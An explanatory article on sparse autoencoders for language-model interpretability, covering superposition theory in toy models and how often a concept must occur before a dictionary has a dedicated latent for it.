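# Concept frequency and which features sparse autoencoders recover

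## What is a sparse autoencoder, and when does it have a feature for a concept?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), or dictionary, is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part, called a latent, ideally stands for one thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script, or an error in a piece of code. Dictionaries cover some concepts and miss others, and whether they cover a concept is closely related to how often it occurs in text. One interpretation is that a dictionary recovers features the language model really has, starting with the most prevalent. Another is that it reflects the statistics of the text its makers ran through the model. To weigh these interpretations, we need to be clear about what a dictionary is and what it would mean for one to "have"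 a concept.

### From neurons to directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the activation vector. Later layers get all their information about the token and its context through vectors of this kind. Interpreting these vectors one number (one neuron) at a time mostly fails. For example, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a single neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

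One suspected cause is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it isn't the only possible cause. If two features lie on perpendicular directions, one for each neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions stay perpendicular and no information is lost. In either case, it is natural to look for a direction in the space of activation vectors, and that direction need not line up with any neuron.

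An SAE therefore approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a weighted sum of directions from a long learned list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here $M$ is the width, the number of latents; $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds; and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how strongly the latent fires, which is zero for nearly all latents on any given token. This half of the network is the decoder. The other half, the encoder, computes the firing strengths:

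$$z_i = \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i, \qquad (f_1, \dots, f_M) = \sigma(z_1, \dots, z_M)$$

where $\mathbf{e}_i$ is a second learned direction for latent $i$, separate from $\mathbf{d}_i$; $b_i$ is a learned constant, the bias; and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 latents. Ordinarily 512 numbers could not pin down 131,072 unknowns, and the problem has a usable answer only because almost all of the unknowns are zero.

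Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small on average over many tokens. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalizes latents in proportion to how strongly they fire, which pushes the network towards using few of them. Without the factor $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$, the network could lower this penalty by shrinking all its firing strengths and lengthening its directions to compensate. Neither term measures whether a latent matches a concept or makes sense to a person.

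Four versions of $\sigma$ appear again and again in the literature:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone, so sparsity has to come from the penalty.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, which makes the penalty unnecessary.
- BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest values across a batch of $n$ tokens, so that one token can use more than $k$ latents and another fewer.
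- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, zeroes whatever falls below it and passes the rest through unchanged, with a penalty on the number of active latents.

The choice of activation function affects when a latent fires. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem with plain ReLU using a latent whose input is high when its feature is present and low, but still positive, when the feature is absent. Suppose the two values are 5 and 1. ReLU outputs 5 and 1, so the latent fires even when the feature is absent. Lowering the encoder's bias by 1 changes the outputs to 4 and 0, which removes the false activation but understates the feature's strength when it is present. JumpReLU with a threshold of 2 outputs 5 and 0, which avoids both errors.

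TopK also avoids the shrinkage. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) brought it to language models at large scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. But TopK uses the same number of latents on every token, even when there is little to describe. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed that rule in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, and their dictionary used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well, and *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) treats both as the state of the art.

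Two numbers describe how much of a dictionary is in use. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, and the alive count is the number of latents that fire at least once on a large sample of text. The other latents are dead. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, each with an L0 below 300, and called a latent dead if it did not fire over 10 million tokens. They found that 2%, 35% and 65% were dead, which leaves roughly 1, 2.7 and 12 million alive. The largest dictionary therefore had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many alive ones. Gao and colleagues used a different initialisation and an extra loss term that reactivates dead latents, and reduced the dead share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4.

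The test for dead latents can mistake a working latent for a dead one if its concept is rare. A latent that works perfectly but fires on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

### Concepts, features and latents

A concept is something a person can name and count in text, such as a chemical element or a city. A feature is a property that the language model itself represents. A latent is a unit of the SAE. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call latents "features", which implies the hoped-for match between the SAE's units and the properties the model represents. But a model may not represent a concept that people find natural, and an SAE may have no latent for a feature that the model does represent.

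Concept frequency, which is how often a concept occurs per token in some body of text, also differs from firing frequency, which is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script that illustrates the difference. Arabic script made up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. If the latent had fired on every Arabic token, its firing frequency would have been 0.13%/0.81, or 0.16%. But it missed examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where another latent fired instead. Its firing frequency was therefore below 0.16%, and could have been above or below the script's frequency of 0.13%.

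Concepts are also hard to count accurately. Templeton and colleagues estimated a concept's frequency by searching for its name with a space on either side, so their count for the element lead also includes the verb.

### Zipf's law

A few things occur very often in text and a great many occur hardly ever. Zipf's law puts this into a formula. Rank the items from most to least common, and the frequency of the $i$-th is

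$$p(i) \propto i^{-s}$$

where $s$ is the frequency exponent. For words, $s$ is close to 1, so the second word should be half as common as the first and the third a third as common. The counts below come from the Brown Corpus, a collection of slightly over a million words of American English.

| Rank | Word | Occurrences | Prediction with s = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | the | 69,971 | (reference) |
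| 2 | of | 36,411 | 34,986 |
| 3 | and | 28,852 | 23,324 |

The exponent has a large effect far down the list. The item at rank 10,000 is 100 times rarer than the first if $s$ is 0.5, 10,000 times rarer if $s$ is 1, and 100 million times rarer if $s$ is 2.

Zipf's law is only approximate. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three versions of it to more than 30,000 English books. One version passed a statistical test on more than 40% of the books, which they considered remarkably good. A single exponent may not fit the whole list of words. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* reports an exponent near 1 for common words and above 2 for rare ones in a large collection of books. These results are for words, and people often make the further assumption that concepts, or a model's features, follow the same curve. Chanin and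 Garriga-Alonso build this assumption into their artificial test data, with $s$ set to 0.5.

### What counts as having a concept

Researchers have used at least three criteria for a match between a latent and a concept.

In principle, the strictest criterion is direction. If the model represents the concept along some direction, a matching latent should add nearly the same one. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activation vectors from 16,384 directions they chose themselves. They pair latents with true directions one to one, choosing the pairing that maximizes total similarity, and report the average cosine of the pairs.

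A second criterion is how well the latent's firings match the concept's occurrences. Precision ($P$) is the share of the latent's firings that fall on the concept, and recall ($R$) is the share of the concept's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. Accuracy would be useless here because, for a concept that occurs 100 times in a million tokens, a latent that never fires is right 99.99% of the time.

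The last is description, by which a latent is dedicated to a concept if its best description is that one specific concept. A language model reads examples on which the latent fires and writes an explanation, which researchers can score by how well it predicts where the latent fires. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents that fired most strongly on the final token, had Sonnet explain each, and asked a human rater whether the explanation singled out the concept. An explanation like "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but one that included "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

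It is easy to construct a case in which the three criteria disagree. Suppose that a text of a million tokens mentions the city of Lyon 100 times, that the model has a direction for Lyon, and that a dictionary contains these three latents (the numbers are invented):

| Latent | Cosine with the model's direction | Firings | On Lyon | Precision | Recall | F1 | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
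| A | 0.95 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | French football matches |
| B | 0.60 | 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | Place names in France |
| C | 0.50 | 300 | 60 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | The city of Lyon |

The Lyon latent is A if we identify it by direction, B if we identify it by when it fires, and C if we identify it by description. Only B fires as often as the concept occurs.

All three cases are plausible. The decoder sets a latent's direction and the encoder determines when it fires, so latent A can add the right vector and still fire too rarely. Latent B's explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues illustrate this fault with a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method gave the explanation "stop" a high score because the method mostly rewarded recall. (Precision and recall here measure how well an explanation predicts a latent, but papers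 also use the terms for how well a latent picks out a concept.) For latent C, an explanation based on the strongest firings can miss what happens at the weak ones. When the Arabic latent fired strongly, it was on Arabic script 98% of the time, compared with only 25% when it barely fired.

The criteria also give different results in experiments. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of their artificial features more variable, every type of SAE they tried matched the features' directions better but had a lower F1. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision. So a claim that a dictionary has latents for some share of concepts means little unless the criterion is known, and results under different criteria are not directly comparable.

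Good reconstruction does not show that an SAE meets any of the three criteria. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues in which two types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance in the data, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine above 0.8. Meeting any of the criteria also does not prove that the model uses the feature. Testing that requires changing the feature and observing the effect on the output.

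### Two bodies of text

The language model is trained on one body of text, which determines what the model represents. Researchers then run a second body of text through the trained model, collect the activation vectors, and train the SAE to reconstruct them. If a concept is missing from the second text, its feature may never appear in those vectors, no matter how well the model learned the concept from the first.

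An SAE's training text can be similar to the text that trained the model or quite different from it. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on a mixture very similar to Sonnet's training data, and they note that this leaves it unclear which text's frequencies matter. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs for OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages that imitates GPT-2's training text. Google trained Gemma on its own mixture, in which the same concept may be considerably more or less common, so a concept's frequency is ambiguous unless the text is specified.

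### Why coverage matters

Someone who wants to know whether a model represents deception, or a particular city, can search the explanations of a dictionary's latents or see which latents fire on a suitable prompt. Neither method can find a concept that has no latent, so an empty result doesn't show whether the model lacks the feature or only the dictionary does. For instance, Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but its largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

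The reconstruction may still contain the information. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. But someone searching for "New York City" would have to know to look for the combination, and neither latent's description would point to it.

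## What does the theory of superposition predict about rare concepts?

A dictionary may lack a latent for a concept because the language model never represented the concept. The theory of superposition predicts which features a network represents when there are more features than dimensions. Most of the theory comes from toy models, which are small, artificial networks where researchers choose the features and can check whether and how the trained network represents each one.

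### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the model that most later work adapts. Its input is a list $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ feature strengths. Each feature is absent (strength zero) with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

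$$\mathbf{h} = W\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{x}' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The vector $\mathbf{h}$ plays the part of a language model's activation vector. Column $W_i$ is the direction for feature $i$. Its length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and 0 if it does not. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_{\mathbf{x}} \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real network's performance would suffer from getting feature $i$ wrong. For an image classifier that has to tell dog breeds apart, floppy ears matter a lot.

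A feature's frequency, $p_i = 1 - S_i$, also affects the loss. If the network ignores a feature and always outputs zero for it, the expected loss from that feature is $I_i p_i / 3$, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. So a feature that is ten times rarer than another has to be ten times as important to add as much to the loss when ignored. In most of the paper's experiments, though, all features have the same sparsity and only their importance differs, so high sparsity there means that all features are equally rare.

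To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator adds up how far every feature's direction, including $W_i$ itself, points along $W_i$. A feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$, and one the network ignores has $D_i = 0$. Two features with opposite directions get $1/(1+1) = 1/2$ each, and five features spaced evenly around a plane get 2/5 each.

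When a network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network represents the two most important in perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features as two opposite pairs and leaves out only the least important. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon. A network with $m$ dimensions and no ReLU represents only the $m$ most important features, however sparse they are.

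### Two features in one dimension

The ReLU's role is easiest to see with two features and a single dimension, a case Shi and colleagues work out with strengths of just 0 or 1. Suppose the features are independent and equally important, and each is present 10% of the time. The network can drop the second feature ($W = [1, 0]$) or store the two in opposite directions ($W = [1, -1]$). If it stores both, $h = x_1 - x_2$, so a positive $h$ indicates the first feature and a negative $h$ the second. In either case, the ReLU sets the other feature's output to 0.

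| Features present | Probability | $h$ when shared | Squared error, shared | Squared error, second dropped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.09 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Sharing fails only when both features are present, since they cancel out. For a general frequency $p$, sharing costs $2p^2$ and dropping costs $p$, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below 1/2. (The comparison slightly flatters sharing. A network with a bias can output the dropped feature's average instead of zero, which lowers the cost of dropping from 0.10 to 0.09.)

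Now let the second feature have importance $I$ while the first keeps importance 1. Dropping the second costs $Ip$, dropping the first costs $p$, and sharing costs $(1 + I)p^2$. Comparing these gives three phases:

- If $I < p/(1-p)$, the network ignores the second feature.
- If $I$ lies between $p/(1-p)$ and $(1-p)/p$, the two features share the dimension.
- If $I > (1-p)/p$, the second feature takes the whole dimension and the first disappears.

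At $p = 0.5$ both boundaries are at 1, so there is no range of $I$ in which the features share. At $p = 0.1$ they share for any $I$ between 0.11 and 9, and at $p = 0.01$ for any $I$ between about 0.01 and 99. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid of sparsities and importances and found the same three outcomes, with sharp transitions between them.

The exact boundaries depend on the setup. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the version without a bias and found a solution missing from the list above. When both features are important and rarely absent, their weights can both have a magnitude of about 0.71 and the same sign, so the network can't distinguish the features.

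### Why rarity both helps and hurts

Packing rare features together adds little loss. In the example, making both features ten times rarer cuts the loss from dropping one by a factor of 10, but cuts the loss from sharing by a factor of 100. Elhage and colleagues also adapt an upper bound from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. By that bound, the number of features that fit into $m$ dimensions is at most proportional to $m / (p \ln(1/p))$. Lowering $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the bound by a factor of 6.7.

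But a rare feature also contributes little to the loss, which suggests that the model should drop it first. The two arguments are compatible because the packing argument applies when all features become rarer together, whereas the argument from the loss applies when one feature becomes rarer than its competitors.

A model won't always drop a feature just because it is rarer than another. Suppose the first feature is present 10% of the time and the second only 0.1%, with equal importance. Dropping the second gives a loss of 0.001, while sharing gives a loss of $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0002$. The loss from sharing is one fifth as large, the same ratio as when both features had a frequency of 10%, because the second feature's frequency multiplies both losses and cancels out. The comparison therefore depends on how often the first feature is present.

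This works because the two directions are opposite and the ReLU removes negative interference. With more features to fit in, some directions have to overlap positively. In a regular pentagon, for example, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31. When a common feature is present at full strength, its neighbour's readout is 0.31 even if the neighbour is absent, and the ReLU does not remove this positive error. If the neighbour is rare, the false reading adds to the loss every time the common feature occurs, while representing the neighbour reduces the loss only on the few occasions when the neighbour occurs. A negative bias can remove the false reading, but it also weakens the readout when the neighbour is present.

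Elhage and colleagues tested how a feature's frequency affects its representation. They started with five equally important features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, and changed the frequency of just one. As that feature became more common, the others moved away from it. As it became rarer, they moved closer. When it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed abruptly to one that arranged the other four features in two opposite pairs and did not represent the rare feature.

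I would not treat 2.5 as a general threshold, since it applies to the case of five features in a plane. Language models clearly store information about some very rare things. Elhage and colleagues point out that these include several of the paper's own authors, who are presumably mentioned far less than once per million tokens.

### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as dividing up a budget. Each feature gets some capacity $C_i$ between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions. (Shi and colleagues show that $C_i$ and the dimensionality $D_i$ are the same quantity.) At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal benefit, meaning that a little more capacity would lower the loss equally for each. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to another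 would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small amount is worth less than this shared marginal benefit, and a full dimension if the last small amount is still worth more.

Features share capacity when each additional unit given to a feature brings less benefit than the last, because it is then better to spread capacity over many features. If each additional unit brings more benefit than the last, every feature gets either full capacity or none.

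To get explicit numbers, Scherlis and colleagues solve a model that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, with too few dimensions. Here $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, have mean 0 and variance 1, and share the same kurtosis $k$, which measures how much of the variation comes from occasional large values. For $k > 3$ the best allocation is

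$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}, \quad \text{cut off at 0 and 1}$$

where $\lambda$ acts as a price that adjusts until the capacities use up the available dimensions. If a feature is zero except with probability $p$, and otherwise uniform around zero, then $k = 9/(5p)$. The formula then gives these allocations:

| Importance relative to the price, $v_i/\lambda$ | $p = 0.6$ ($k = 3$) | $p = 0.1$ ($k = 18$) | $p = 0.01$ ($k = 180$) |
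| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sparsity thus creates a middle range of features that receive part of a dimension, and extends that range to less important features. But the model holds every feature's variance at 1, so a feature that occurs less often has to be stronger when it does occur. A concept that is ten times rarer and no stronger has a tenth of the variance, and rescaling it to variance 1 would divide its $v_i$ by ten. The table's columns therefore describe cases in which all features are rarer, whereas a single rare concept mostly moves down the rows, to lower $v_i$.

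### When frequencies follow a power law

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives features the kind of skewed frequencies found in text, which neither of these papers does. It uses almost the same network as Elhage and colleagues. All features are equally important, and feature $i$ has frequency $p_i \propto i^{-s}$. One set of experiments used 1,000 features, between 10 and 100 dimensions, and $s = 1$.

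The share of features that the network represented depended heavily on weight decay, which normally shrinks the weights a little at every training step. Liu and colleagues counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. With strong weight decay, the network represented a share of roughly $m/n$, or between 1% and 10% here, and these were mostly the most common features. With negative weight decay, which pushes every direction towards length 1, it represented close to 100%. Weight decay still controlled the share when $s$ changed.

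This fits the earlier arithmetic. When the second feature's frequency fell from 10% to 0.1%, sharing still produced a fifth of the loss that dropping did, but the difference shrank from 0.08 to 0.0008. A slight pressure towards smaller weights can cancel a difference that small.

Under strong weight decay, the loss closely matches the total frequency of the features the network ignores. This total can be modest even when the network ignores most features. With $s = 1$, the 100 most common of 1,000 features account for 69% of all occurrences, so a network that represents only those features eliminates 69% of the loss while ignoring 90% of the features.

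Even when a network represents every feature, frequency affects how cleanly each one is stored. Liu and colleagues found that the most common features had direction vectors longer than 1 and nearly perpendicular to one another, while rarer features had slightly shorter vectors that overlapped more. With $n$ features and $m$ dimensions, the cleaner group contained about $m^2/2n$ of the features, up to 100%. For 1,000 features, that means about 20% with 20 dimensions and 80% with 40.

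*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a similar divide using word frequencies from natural text. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout was enough to recover the 522 most frequent words, but another 4,073 words required a nonlinear one. In the two-feature example, a ReLU readout recovers the features almost perfectly as they become rarer, but the best linear readout never explains more than half of either feature's variance. A linear test could therefore easily miss a rare feature that is present.

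*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial from full representation by estimating the effective number of represented features from the lengths of their directions. If this number lies between $m$ and $n$, representation is partial and the network leaves out some features; if it equals $n$, representation is full. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) models importance separately from frequency by scaling the target for feature $i$ by $i^{-b}$, so that both fall with rank. With a squared-error loss, the error from leaving out feature $i$ then falls as $i^{-(s+2b)}$, much more steeply than it would from frequency alone. If rare concepts in real text tend to matter more when they occur, the error would fall less steeply than that frequency-only rate.

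Liu and colleagues examined four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the models represent all their tokens in strong superposition. Their evidence comes from the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for each token, so the features they studied are vocabulary items. This does not show that a middle layer represents every minor politician. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, $m^2/2$ is about 8.4 million, far above the size of any usual vocabulary, but nobody knows how it compares with the number of concepts.

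### From a dimension in the model to a latent in the dictionary

A feature can have a dedicated latent in an SAE without having a dedicated dimension in the model ($D_i = 1$). None of the five features in the pentagon has a dedicated dimension, but an SAE with five latents could in principle have one for each feature. A feature with a dedicated dimension can also lack its own latent if the SAE is too small or combines it with something else.

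Under the theory, no dictionary latent can match a feature whose direction has length zero in the model, because that feature adds nothing to the activation vectors. A latent might still fire when the concept occurs, but only by responding to other features that occur with it.

Elhage and colleagues found that if two features tend to occur together and the network has room for only one, it represents their sum, along $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$, and does not represent their difference. A model could represent two obscure people this way if text nearly always mentions them together. A latent that covered both people would then represent the model accurately, even though it would look like a failure to anyone looking for a latent specific to one of them.

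Beyond that, the theory predicts little about which represented features get latents. The toy model's loss weights each feature by its importance, while an SAE's loss includes only the error in reconstructing the activation vector and a penalty for using latents. A rare feature might therefore be important to the model but reduce the SAE's loss very little. The toy network also learns its directions and its readout together, whereas an SAE has to infer the directions from activation vectors alone. Shi and colleagues treat these as separate problems, because features may be readable through known directions even if those directions can't be discovered from data. The theory also doesn't specify how many latents an SAE should have. As Elhage and colleagues note, each neuron in a model without superposition would represent one feature, so the features could be counted, but researchers training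 an SAE have to choose the number of latents.

Whether real models represent rare concepts depends largely on their importance and sparsity curves, which no one has measured and which Elhage and colleagues list among their open questions. If real models are like Liu and colleagues' networks with strong weight decay, many rare concepts have no direction to find, which partly explains why dictionaries lack features for them. If real models are like the networks that represent everything, the directions exist and the dictionaries miss them. Claude 3 Sonnet could name London boroughs that had no feature in its dictionary. This suggests that dictionaries sometimes miss concepts the model represents, although being able to name a borough does not prove that the layer under study has a separate direction for it.

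The toy models also assume an endless supply of fresh data, an assumption that doesn't fit a concept mentioned only a handful of times in the training text. A later note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the online series in which *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared, reports that when data is limited, the networks store individual training examples as if they were features, and they learn general features only when there is enough data. A language model may therefore have memorized particular passages about the rarest concepts without forming any general feature that a latent could match.

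## How common must a concept be before a dictionary has a latent for it?

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found that a dictionary with $N$ alive latents had roughly an even chance of having a dedicated latent for a concept that occurs once in $N$ tokens. This was the first measurement of its kind. If the rule also holds for rarer concepts and other models, dictionaries have to be enormous to cover what a model has learned.

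### The measurement on Claude 3 Sonnet

Sonnet could name tens of individual streets in many London boroughs, yet only about 60% of the boroughs, or 19 of 32, have a latent in its largest dictionary. To find out which concepts get latents, Templeton and colleagues studied four categories whose members are easier to count (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each, including both common and very rare ones, and favoured those with a one-word name that rarely means anything else. In the description-based test they used, a human rater decides whether any of Sonnet's explanations of the five most active latents singles out the concept or part of it. They measured each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text resembling the SAE's training data.

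Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a latent, and those mentioned rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and coverage changed at a similar frequency in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a latent at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive latents. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries approximately overlapped.

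If $p$ is the concept's frequency per token, the rescaled frequency is $r = pN$. The shared curve looked like a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, when plotted against the logarithm of frequency. A standard curve of that shape is

$$P(\text{dedicated latent}) = \frac{1}{1 + (r_0/r)^{\beta}}$$

where $r_0$, the 50% point, is slightly below 1 and $\beta$ sets the steepness. With $\beta = 1$, a concept ten times rarer than the 50% point would still have a latent 9% of the time. With $\beta = 2$, it would have one only 1% of the time. The threshold is therefore a matter of odds, and some concepts on either side of it will be exceptions.

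The table applies the rule to a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens and to one that occurs once in a billion.

| Dictionary | Alive latents | Approximate 50% point | $r$, once in 12 million | $r$, once in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 0.09 | 0.001 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1.0 | 0.012 |

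The concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has a slightly better than even chance of having a latent in the largest dictionary and a lower chance in the other two. The concept that occurs once in a billion tokens is far below the threshold in all three.

The definition of an SAE doesn't require the threshold to be near $1/N$. The latents' firing frequencies sum to L0, so the average alive latent fires with frequency L0$/N$. If L0 is 200, the average alive latent in the largest dictionary fires once in 60,000 tokens, which is 200 times as often as a concept at the threshold occurs. A latent dedicated to such a concept, if it fires on little else, must be among the rarest-firing in the dictionary.

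### From 12 million latents to a billion

Templeton and colleagues infer that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion alive latents to have one for a once-in-a-billion concept, 83 times as many as their largest dictionary has. For a model with 8,192 dimensions, a billion latents would need about 16 trillion weights, because each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction.

The amount of training text may also have to grow in proportion to the number of latents, if an SAE must encounter a concept some fixed number of times to learn it. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training tokens, so 83 times as many latents would then take about 6,900 times as much compute. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They estimated that finding them all,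 in every layer, would take much more compute than training Sonnet did, which they considered untenable without more efficient methods.

There is some evidence that latents need a lot of data, although it does not establish how many times a concept must occur. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, 2% of latents passed a strict reproducibility test with 5 million tokens, and 29% passed with 50 million. Reconstruction often came close to its final quality with much less data than reproducibility needed. A concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens would appear, on average, 0.4 times in 5 million tokens and four times in 50 million. It is therefore unsurprising that short training runs can reconstruct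 most activation vectors well without learning a stable set of latents.

The extrapolation to a billion is also sensitive to the exact form of the rule. Suppose the 50% point falls as $N^{-a}$, where $N$ is the number of alive latents and the rule has $a = 1$. The number of alive latents grew about 11-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, so the 50% point should have fallen 11-fold if $a$ is 1, 7-fold if it is 0.8 and 19-fold if it is 1.2. Those differences could be hard to see on a plot whose frequencies span several powers of ten. But for a once-in-a-billion concept, $a = 0.8$ implies about 3 billion alive latents and $a = 1.2$ implies about 480 million.

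Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law. If dictionaries cover the most common concepts, and the number they cover grows in proportion to $N$, then $a$ equals the frequency exponent $s$. That exponent is close to 1 for common words but may not be for concepts.

### Errors in the counts

The search for an element's name between two spaces counts the verb "lead" as the element. It also misses names followed by punctuation, such as "zinc," and "zinc.", as well as plurals and names in other languages, even though many of Sonnet's latents respond to the same concept in several languages.

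The effect of these errors depends on whether they affect all concepts equally. If the search found half the mentions of every concept, all true frequencies would be twice the estimates. The 50% point would then be at nearly $2/N$ instead of nearly $1/N$, but the three curves would still overlap. Uneven errors would blur the curve and make it look less steep than it is. The finding that the threshold is inversely proportional to the number of alive latents is therefore more reliable than the finding that it is almost exactly one over that number.

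String searches seem to make uneven errors. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what language models know back to their training text, compares searches for entities' names with a method that identifies the entities themselves. Searching for the standard name sometimes retrieved fewer than ten passages for very common entities and none for moderately common ones. Adding alternative names retrieved more passages, but much of the increase was probably noise, since many of those names are ambiguous. These problems should be milder for Templeton and colleagues, because they chose words with few other meanings.

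The count of alive latents is also uncertain, especially for the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues sampled 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never firing in that sample and being counted as dead, so the sample is too small to count latents at the threshold reliably. The error is probably smaller in practice, because most latents also fire weakly on related text.

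### What the rater's judgement leaves out

The rater could miss a dedicated latent in two ways. First, the rater saw explanations of only the five latents that fired most strongly, so a dedicated latent that ranked sixth did not count. Second, Sonnet might have explained a specific latent too broadly. If explanations are worse for rare concepts, some of the rare concepts that seemed to lack a latent actually had one that was poorly explained.

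But the test is also lenient, since a latent passes if it fires strongly on one short phrase and has the right explanation, even if it ignores most other mentions of the concept. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they found it hard to measure how reliably a latent fires when its concept is present. As a basic check, they gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in various languages, and the bridge's latent was the most active on average in every example. This check covered one very famous landmark, so it is weak evidence about concepts near the threshold.

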